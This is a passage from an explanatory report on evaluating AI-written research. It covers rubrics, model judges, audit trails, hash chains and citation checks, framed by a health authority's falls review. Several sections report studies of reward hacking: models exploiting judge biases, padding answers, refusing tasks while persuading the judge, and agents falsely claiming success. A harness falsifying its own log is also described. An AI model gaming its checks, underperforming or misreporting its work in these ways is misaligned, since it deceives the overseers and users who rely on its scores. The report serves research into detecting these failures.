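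Rubric writers can also build in assumptions about which answers should win. Chen and colleagues checked their legal rubrics by scoring three models of different sizes from the same family. They revised rubrics that failed to separate the models or put them in the wrong order, and dropped questions that still didn't separate good answers from bad. This process removes vague criteria, but it could also remove a sound question on which a smaller model did better.

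A rubric can only cover what its author thought of. The authority could require the falls review to discuss the four trials that found no benefit, but only if it already knew about them. A criterion such as "includes all important trials" avoids this problem by leaving the checker to decide which trials are important.

Writing rubrics is also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for 872 questions, or $177 each, whereas having an expert apply a finished rubric cost about $1.50 per question. The expense makes sense for a benchmark that will score dozens of models on the same questions, but much less for a single literature review, where writing a detailed rubric could take as long as checking the review directly.

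Moving the judgement into the rubric still has advantages. The authority has to state its standard before it sees the work, so it can't adjust the standard to suit a conclusion it likes. Other people can read the criteria and object to them. Two advisers who disagree about the recommendation may find that they differ only on how much a prevented fracture is worth, which is much easier to discuss. But rubrics make scoring consistent without settling what good work is. To test the rubrics, a researcher could have two groups of experts separately write criteria for the same task, then check whether both sets rank the same reports in the same order.

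### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

The model judge in *EuroExec*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Its τ with an expert was between 0.47 and 0.51, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute this higher agreement to the judge's exaggerated scores, which were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. They warn against concluding that the judge represents experts better than another expert would.

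Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because τ depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching the scale doesn't change. A simpler explanation is that the judge was more consistent. Suppose half the variation in each expert's scores reflects quality and half is personal noise. Two experts' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, while the scores of a judge that measured quality without noise would have a correlation of 0.71 with either expert's.

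Consistency can also arise without good judgement. On average, the experts ranked the six models in a clear order. A judge that recognised each model's style and always ranked the models in that order would agree fairly well with every expert, even if it never detected a bad answer from a strong model. The authority needs a judge that can detect such answers, because it has one review to assess and does not need to know which model is usually best.

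### Shared error

The main objection to relying on agreement is that checkers may share an error, as models trained on similar text can. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well model judges agreed with each other and with people. In one experiment, five models and three people scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two scorers.

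| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented facts | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. The first column alone would suggest that the judges were as reliable as a human panel.

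The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the one people share, since random noise can't explain this gap. If judges and people were measuring the same quality and differed only by independent noise, the last column would equal the square root of the product of the other two. For acceptable language, that would be 0.36, but the actual figure is 0.21.

The paper's counter-example is its third criterion, which covers requirements that a checker can verify. On this criterion, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation between two people. The scorers and answers were the same as before, so these judges aren't unreliable in general. It is less clear that subjectivity explains the difference. Whether an answer invents facts isn't a matter of taste, and a judge may do badly at detecting invented facts because it lacks the evidence to check them. The verifiable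 group also contains only one criterion.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much extra model judges help by comparing each scorer with the average of two people. On meeting the task's requirements, the average of two judges did slightly better than a third person. On acceptable language, the average of five judges had a correlation of about 0.38 with the two people, against 0.43 for a third person, and the researchers estimate from the trend that an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40. On invented facts, the estimated limit was 0.43, against 0.44 for a third person. On these last two criteria, any number of these judges would therefore agree with the two people slightly less than one more person would.

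The five judges included older models such as GPT-4. The gap was large in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu. A separate experiment on community health advice in three Indian languages used more judges, some of them newer. When choosing the better of two answers, these judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.45 and with people at a kappa of 0.13.

Judges also agreed closely in *LexRubric*, where three alternative judges put pairs of models in the same order as the main judge about 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings don't depend on the choice of judge. The human experts agreed with the main judge's order 90% of the time, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges ranked 18 models, some of them very weak, while the experts ranked six. Agreement among judges also can't reveal an error that they all make, and Dorner and colleagues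 proved that even agreement with people doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

With clear criteria, judges share fewer of their errors. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three leading models from different companies and found an average overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. They conclude that the models are not interchangeable. But if the mistakes were independent, the overlap would be no higher than the models' error rates, which were about 7% on research reports and 13% on coding records. A second judge from another company would therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than if the two erred independently.

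Judges may also agree with people less when the work comes from an AI system. Nagl and colleagues compared their legal judge's grades with the average of the human reviewers' grades. The correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people, alone or with AI help, and 0.64 for those written by AI systems. They also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer, by checking whether its grades came about as close as that reviewer's to the grades given by the person who set the task, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but against none on AI-written ones. The other five judges they tried also did worse on AI-written work. The sample included only 15 AI-written solutions, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a judge tested only on human-written work may be less reliable when used to check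 AI-written work.

For the falls review, the authority could have experts score a small sample of AI-written reviews and compare the three kinds of agreement for each criterion. If a model judge agrees with the experts almost as well as the experts agree with each other about whether a passage supports a claim, a second judge from another company is a cheap way to catch more mistakes. If the judges agree mainly with each other about whether a trial was well conducted, the money is better spent on another expert. That expert should record a verdict before seeing any model's answer, because an expert who starts from the model's answer may repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

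## Experiments that train models to satisfy a judge

Agreement rates usually measure how well judges perform on ordinary work, which nobody has selected or shaped to score well. But developers also use model judges to pick the best of many drafts and to train models by rewarding the output a judge approves. A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can fail badly in both roles.

### Picking winners from a large pool

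Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 candidate reviews, of which only 10 are good. A judge that accepts 90% of good reviews and 5% of bad ones would accept 9 good reviews and about 50 bad ones, so about 85% of the reviews it accepts would be bad. If good reviews were common, most of the reviews the same judge accepts would be good.

| Good reviews among 1,000 | Good reviews accepted | Bad reviews accepted | Share of accepted reviews that are bad | Judge's overall accuracy |
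|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% | 95.0% |

Further down the table, the judge is more accurate but its approval is less useful, because most of its correct verdicts there are rejections of bad reviews.

In this example the judge's error rates stay the same, but training can change them. The bad reviews that the judge accepts may have something in common, such as a confident tone. A model rewarded for approval learns to write more reviews with that feature, whether or not they are good. If nearly all its bad reviews have it, the judge will accept nearly all of them, although the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a higher score without doing the job better.

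### How rubric scores become rewards

Developers often use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. The developer writes or generates a rubric for each prompt and gives every criterion a weight. Some criteria describe merits and others describe faults.
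2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. A model judge decides which criteria apply to each answer.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely.
6. The process repeats for hundreds of steps, with new answers each time.

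The formula in the fourth step is

reward = (weight of merits present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose the rubric for the falls review gives 10 points for a recommendation that follows from the evidence and 3 points for each of six easier criteria, such as mentioning cost. A draft that gets only the recommendation right scores 10/28, or 0.36. A draft with the wrong recommendation that meets four of the easier criteria scores 12/28, or 0.43. Training on these two drafts would make the model write more like the second.

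### When the scores diverge

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. They used a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score used for training kept rising.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then declined while the training judge's climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment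 on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The initial gap could simply mean that GPT-4o-mini is more lenient. But constant leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, which gave little indication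 of how differently they would perform in training.

A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a known bias by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of bias and task, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell. One model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

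The model began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting the judge's bias towards certain words around step 116, towards a certain format around step 301 and towards self-praise around step 478. Features that already tended to appear in good answers emerged sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. In the remaining two combinations, the model never exploited the bias. A short training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

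### When the rubric leaves something out

A model can also exploit gaps in a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three-model panel compare the medical answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the more accurate judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

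This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the model for including something, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out undesirable content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a small model's rubric scores with its scores on criteria that physicians had written and that training never used. Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care. A model, not a clinician, applied the physicians' criteria. On writing tasks, however, two model judges that saw no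 rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers could run this test on a rubric before training with it.

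### When the stronger judge is fooled too

These experiments mostly rely on a second model to measure quality, and that model can also be wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and the best agreed with the reference judge at about 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Yet every model trained with the judges that scored immediately showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger judges delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 0.90, but the models still exploited it.

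Other judges reasoned before giving a score. Their agreement with the reference judge was about the same, but the reference judge gave high marks to the models trained with them. Those marks did not reflect real improvement. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of these models, it had consistently refused the task and added text meant to persuade the judge that the refusal was right. This approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and ranked the model above Gemini 2.5 on a creative-writing benchmark.

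The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Without that step, they agreed with the reference judge slightly less, and the models trained to satisfy them no longer fooled it. The reasoning judges may have picked up the reference judge's blind spots, so a model that learned to exploit a reasoning judge could also exploit the reference judge. If so, a score from a second model can understate the damage in other experiments too.

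### Debate as a training method

Developers could also use debate during training to stop a model from exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six of those times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

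When a solver was trained without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text aimed at influencing the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the stability could come from slower training.

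Debate also needed balancing. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, although a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference, because the critic was rewarded for defeating the solver. In a separate experiment, a critic trained on the right answers learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge.

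Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, accuracy improved, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the critic did this with spurious criticisms, and that the exploitation worsened during training. They suggest their own results differed partly because they used harder problems, which gave both the solver and the critic more to learn.

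A solver can improve even while the judge becomes less reliable. Suppose the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. But anyone relying on the judge would reject 70% of the right solutions. Debate could therefore help a developer train the system that writes the falls review without giving the health authority a reliable way to check the review.

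Prover–estimator debate, another form of debate, has had less encouraging results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train models on long reasoning tasks with known answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the models still learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind researchers predict that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can often point to a false step. Nobody yet knows whether debate training would improve a recommendation about exercise classes.

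### Changing or hiding the criteria

A model has less opportunity to exploit a criterion that doesn't always count. Yang and colleagues tested this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. When they dropped about half the criteria, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

Dropping some criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when every criterion counted. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small gain in medicine could be chance.

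*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a different scoring method, which groups related criteria and awards points for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a specified failure. A model can no longer make up for a missed decision with easy points in the same group. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

Criteria that training never uses can also show when a model is getting worse. The physicians' criteria showed a decline that the rubric score did not. But if a developer trains 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best on such criteria, the criteria become part of the selection process and give less independent evidence.

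### Using several judges

In the example with 1,000 candidates, 85% of the reviews the judge accepts are bad. Requiring a second judge with the same error rates to accept them too would reduce that share to 23% if the two judges' mistakes were independent. If both judges made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 85%. Training a model against both judges also encourages it to find errors they share.

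Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of such shared weaknesses. Among the more than 53,000 false credits they classified, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

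Both judges that the false refusals fooled, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, came from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have caught them.

### Going back to experts

None of these studies tests periodic relabelling by experts, but their results suggest that it could warn when a judge starts wrongly crediting more criteria. Suppose experts checked 100 newly credited medical criteria near the start of training and another 100 near the end. If they agreed with the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, they would reject about 39 of the first set and 65 of the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Labels from before training would not reveal this increase, because they describe the judge's errors on a different kind of answer.

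Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's criteria. It was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could help a developer decide when to pay for expert labels.

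Expert labels may be less effective for correcting a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code quality closer to reference ratings. The improvement soon levelled off, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

### Adding checks that a program can run

Length and confident language don't affect the result of a mechanical check. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined such a check with a rubric in mathematics. Part of the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. The judge tied each rubric criterion to a step in the solution, and the reward or penalty for that criterion applied only to that step.

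This addresses a weakness of giving a whole solution one score, which rewards or penalises all its steps together. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

Ordinary rubric rewards also encouraged the model to look careful. In 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, it kept rewriting and rechecking its work, often without finishing. The new method reduced this to 26.5% and raised the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps from 34.5% to 46.7%. Even with an answer key, the model still kept rewriting and rechecking in about a quarter of attempts.

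Wahi argues for mechanical checks in systems where one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and the version with the best score is kept. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a judge's rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. That default happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the broken judge as the best version.

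In Wahi's redesigned system, a proposed change must pass mechanical checks and a review by a model judge, which cannot overrule a failed check. The system then tests the change and keeps it only if the pass rate does not fall. The tests include cases that are impossible to pass legitimately, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

The evidence for this design is limited. Wahi reports experience with working systems rather than a controlled comparison. The test sets contain 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. A model supplied 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores for code quality. The reviewer is still a model judge with its own weaknesses.

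A developer training a system to write the falls review could use mechanical checks in a similar way. A draft with an invented quotation or a miscalculated average would earn no reward, so the model could not make up for the error with points elsewhere. The judge would still have to score the recommendation in every draft that passed, and training could teach the model to exploit that judgement.

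## What records of the work can show

A judge that reads only the finished falls review has to guess how the AI system produced it. With an audit trail, the health authority can check things the text doesn't show, such as whether the system opened the papers it cites.

### What an audit trail contains

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts and model versions | What did someone ask for, and which system did the work? |
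| Searches and other tool calls, with times | What did the system do, and in what order? |
| Copies of the sources it opened | What evidence did it have for each claim? |
| Intermediate files, such as the list of excluded trials | Does the final review match the work? |
| Reviewers' decisions | Who approved or changed what? |

According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), a record of the work should link each claim to its evidence and each file to the earlier files it was made from, as well as listing events in order. In the falls review, a reader should be able to trace the average effect to a script's output, and from there to the trial data. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds that the record should explain why the work took the path it did, for example which model output led the system to drop a trial.

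Developers have not settled on a common format for recording an agent's run, according to a survey cited in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant. AI agents rarely check their final report against their own records unless prompted, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, so someone else has to do it.

### How much records help a checker

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied papers by two AI systems that run experiments and write up the results. They asked a model to detect four kinds of flaw, such as reporting only the experiments that turned out well. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

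Records help most when the evidence is easy to find. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) falsified 25 of 50 claims taken from their research system's report on classifying stars. A model auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the system's records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Auditors did worse with two other systems' records, partly because the evidence was scattered. In one case, a falsified report gave an error rate as 34% instead of 43%, and auditors caught the change in only five of nine audits because the correct figure was buried in a notebook's output.

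The team also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an AI auditor and the full records found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and code averaged 0.25. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the AI auditor. In both experiments, the team also planted mismatches between the report and the work, which records are best at exposing.

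### How a hash chain reveals edits

A trail is less useful if its owner can rewrite it unnoticed. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. Each entry carries a *digest*, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's digest.

Suppose the digest is the last two digits of three times the previous digest plus the number recorded, starting from zero.

| Entry | Previous digest | Calculation | Digest |
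|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The search returned 40 papers | 00 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2. The system opened 16 of them | 40 | 3 × 40 + 16 = 136 | 36 |
| 3. It pooled 12 trials in the table | 36 | 3 × 36 + 12 = 120 | 20 |

The log shows that the system opened four papers it didn't use. If someone hides this by changing 16 to 12, the second digest becomes 32, which no longer matches the 36 carried in the third entry. The editor could also recalculate the third entry, but that would change the final digest from 20 to 08. The authority would notice if it had kept its own copy of the original final digest.

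This toy digest is easy to defeat, since 116 papers would give the same result as 16. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHA-256 and starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS". Its checking program recalculates every digest and reports the position of the first mismatch.

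A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the AI system wrote it. If the system had recorded 12 papers from the start, the digests would be 40, 32 and 08, and the chain would pass every check. It would also pass if the system had never recorded a search.

### Why a second record matters

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness. An AI agent runs inside a program called a *harness*, which passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 logs, but a second log, kept by a separate program, exposed every falsification.

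Gaps also occur without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. It rejects certain replies, such as those that request several tools at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

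Comparing a log with a second, outside record detects alterations much better than careful reading does. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 logs, one of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the outside record caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

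*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented example to show how much a second record can establish. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server's log shows four from the same account. Either the agent or a person could have sent the extra email, and determining which requires more evidence. Zhao and colleagues prove that one confirmed email without approval disproves the firm's claim, provided that the log of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires independent evidence that would have revealed any such email.

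Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would be enough to settle a particular claim. For the falls review, the authority could make the AI system download papers through the authority's own server, which would keep an independent list of them.

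### A chain that outlives its evidence

Alpay and Başaran (2026) used hash-linked records for measurements of graphics processors in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. Each number in their paper links to the calculation that produced it, which links to the raw observations. All the links lead up to a single digest for the whole record. A reader can recalculate everything from the archive of 240 observations without owning a graphics processor, and needs only seven digests to check one of the 70 published numbers against the record.

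The record also contains a version of Freivalds' test that allows for rounding errors. The test uses random numbers to check a matrix product, and the researchers originally published the seed for those numbers so that readers could repeat it. But a dishonest producer could then predict the numbers, and a product that was wrong by half its overall size passed. Comparing four processors didn't help, because they all had the same planted error and agreed with one another. The researchers fixed the test by deriving the random numbers from a digest of the claimed product, so that any change to the product also changes the test.

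Alpay and Başaran also studied what happens when a processor is no longer available. Its record still verifies, but nobody can repeat the measurements on that processor, which leaves the record "intact as a structure and hollow as evidence". On a different processor, they reproduced all 20 of the retired one's rounding-error measurements and all eight findings about whether its results repeat exactly, but not its eight speed figures, which depended on that particular device. Similarly, if a website changes after a literature search, a saved copy preserves what the system read, but it may be impossible to repeat the search.

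### Four tests of a passing score

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used records to decide which benchmark scores to believe. They ran five AI agents on 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark graded mostly by programs, and applied four tests.

| Test | Method | Results for the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Rerun the grading program on the saved output | 2 to 9 passes per agent became failures |
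| Reward hacking | Trace each answer to a calculation or source | 10% to 51% of runs had answers with no traceable work behind them |
| Deception | Compare the agent's claim of success with the regraded result | 17 to 55 false claims per agent |
| Reliability | Repeat the task five times | The result changed between pass, partial and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks |

The first three rows cover the 97 tasks that the researchers could regrade, and the last row covers 50 tasks that every agent repeated. Models helped label evidence by majority vote, but fixed rules determined the verdicts.

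On one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks, and regrading confirmed the score. But the agent had copied from the prompt an answer it was supposed to calculate, and it failed two of five repeats. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four tests on a task about pricing financial options. All 60 of its answer values had a traceable source, and it got full marks in every repeat.

Only 19 of the 84 passes on the repeated tasks (22.6%) cleared all four tests. The researchers then applied the tests to public runs by five agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four. Instability was the main reason passes failed the tests, since 68 of the 180 came from tasks where the agent passed some of its five runs and failed others.

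A correct and honest pass could still fail these tests. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 41% chance of mixed results over five runs. The researchers also counted a pass as untrusted if they couldn't regrade it. Leaving those passes out raises the 22.6% to 25.7%. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) instead marks results with missing evidence as unscored.

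The tests can also accept passes they should reject. The reliability test checks only whether the repeats agree, so one pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash counted as trusted although all five repeats scored zero. The test that traces answers is easy to evade. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean, it flagged 36 of the 38 answers that no code had produced, but only 2 of the 45 that code had written out. The reliability figures are also unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46% in another set that covered 50 of those tasks.

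The authority has no program that can grade the recommendation, but it can adapt the other three tests. It can trace each number in the table to a script's output and compare the system's account of what it read with the download log. It can also commission the review five times to see whether the recommendation changes, though getting the same recommendation each time wouldn't show that it is right.

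### Following the citations

A review's citations are an audit trail that every reader can see. The first check is whether each cited work exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) searched scholarly databases and publishers' websites for each reference, then compared its title, authors, year and other details against the records it found.

The next step is to check whether the source supports the claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from AI-written reports against excerpts from the cited sources. They accepted a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. In 85% of the disagreements between a model judge and the researchers, the judge called a claim fully supported and the researcher did not. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without those claims, they and the judge agreed 75% of the time on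 whether a claim was fully supported. An authority that relied on such a judge would mostly err by accepting claims that a person would question. People make mistakes too. In a study by Huang and colleagues, specialists judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly.

A source can also support a claim without being reliable, so *DEER* (2025) rates reliability separately and doesn't count a personal blog the same as official statistics. It records an error when a paywall prevents the check. *ReportBench* (2025) has several models vote on claims without citations, so any mistakes the models share can affect the result.

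Internal records can show where a citation error began. In some systems, several AI agents write research notes and another combines them into a report. For *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared sentences in the report with those notes, the plan and the list of sources. If a note is right and the report is wrong, the error arose during writing. But this comparison can't reveal that a note misstates its source, because the report will match the note.

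A sentence with a real source can still mislead by leaving something out. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model judge check that claims keep the source's conditions, scale, dates and denominators. Suppose a trial offered exercise classes to 200 people. The 80 who attended regularly had 35% fewer falls than a comparison group, but the 200 as a whole had only 8% fewer. "The classes cut falls by 35%" omits that the figure covers only regular attenders, so a careful checker would reject it. "Regular attenders had 35% fewer falls" is fully supported, but it could mislead the authority, because people fit enough to attend regularly may fall less anyway.

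### Questioning the author

Another kind of evidence comes from questioning the person responsible for the work. Someone can now submit an AI-written manuscript without understanding it, and a signed statement of authorship won't reveal this. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised exam on the manuscript. An AI model reads the paper and the author's description of their contribution, writes questions and grades the answers. The questions might cover why the author chose a certain method or when the main finding would stop holding.

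In one study, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. They had 15 minutes for each set. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones.

The researchers measured how well the scores separated the two groups using *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible pass mark. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen own-paper score is higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The exam's AUC was 0.90. There were 31 scores of each kind, so the own-paper score was higher in about 865 of the 961 possible pairs.

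The multiple-choice questions did little to separate the groups, because people could search the paper for the answers. Their AUC was 0.595, and leaving them out raised the overall AUC to 0.934.

Despite its high AUC, the exam isn't safe to use for automatic rejections. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so about one in five real authors would look like a non-author. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions come from people who don't understand their papers. Even if the exam caught all 100, it would also flag about 180 of the 900 others, so most of the people it flagged would be real authors. Junior researchers may be at particular risk, since all three participants who scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one were junior. Many participants also disputed the grading.

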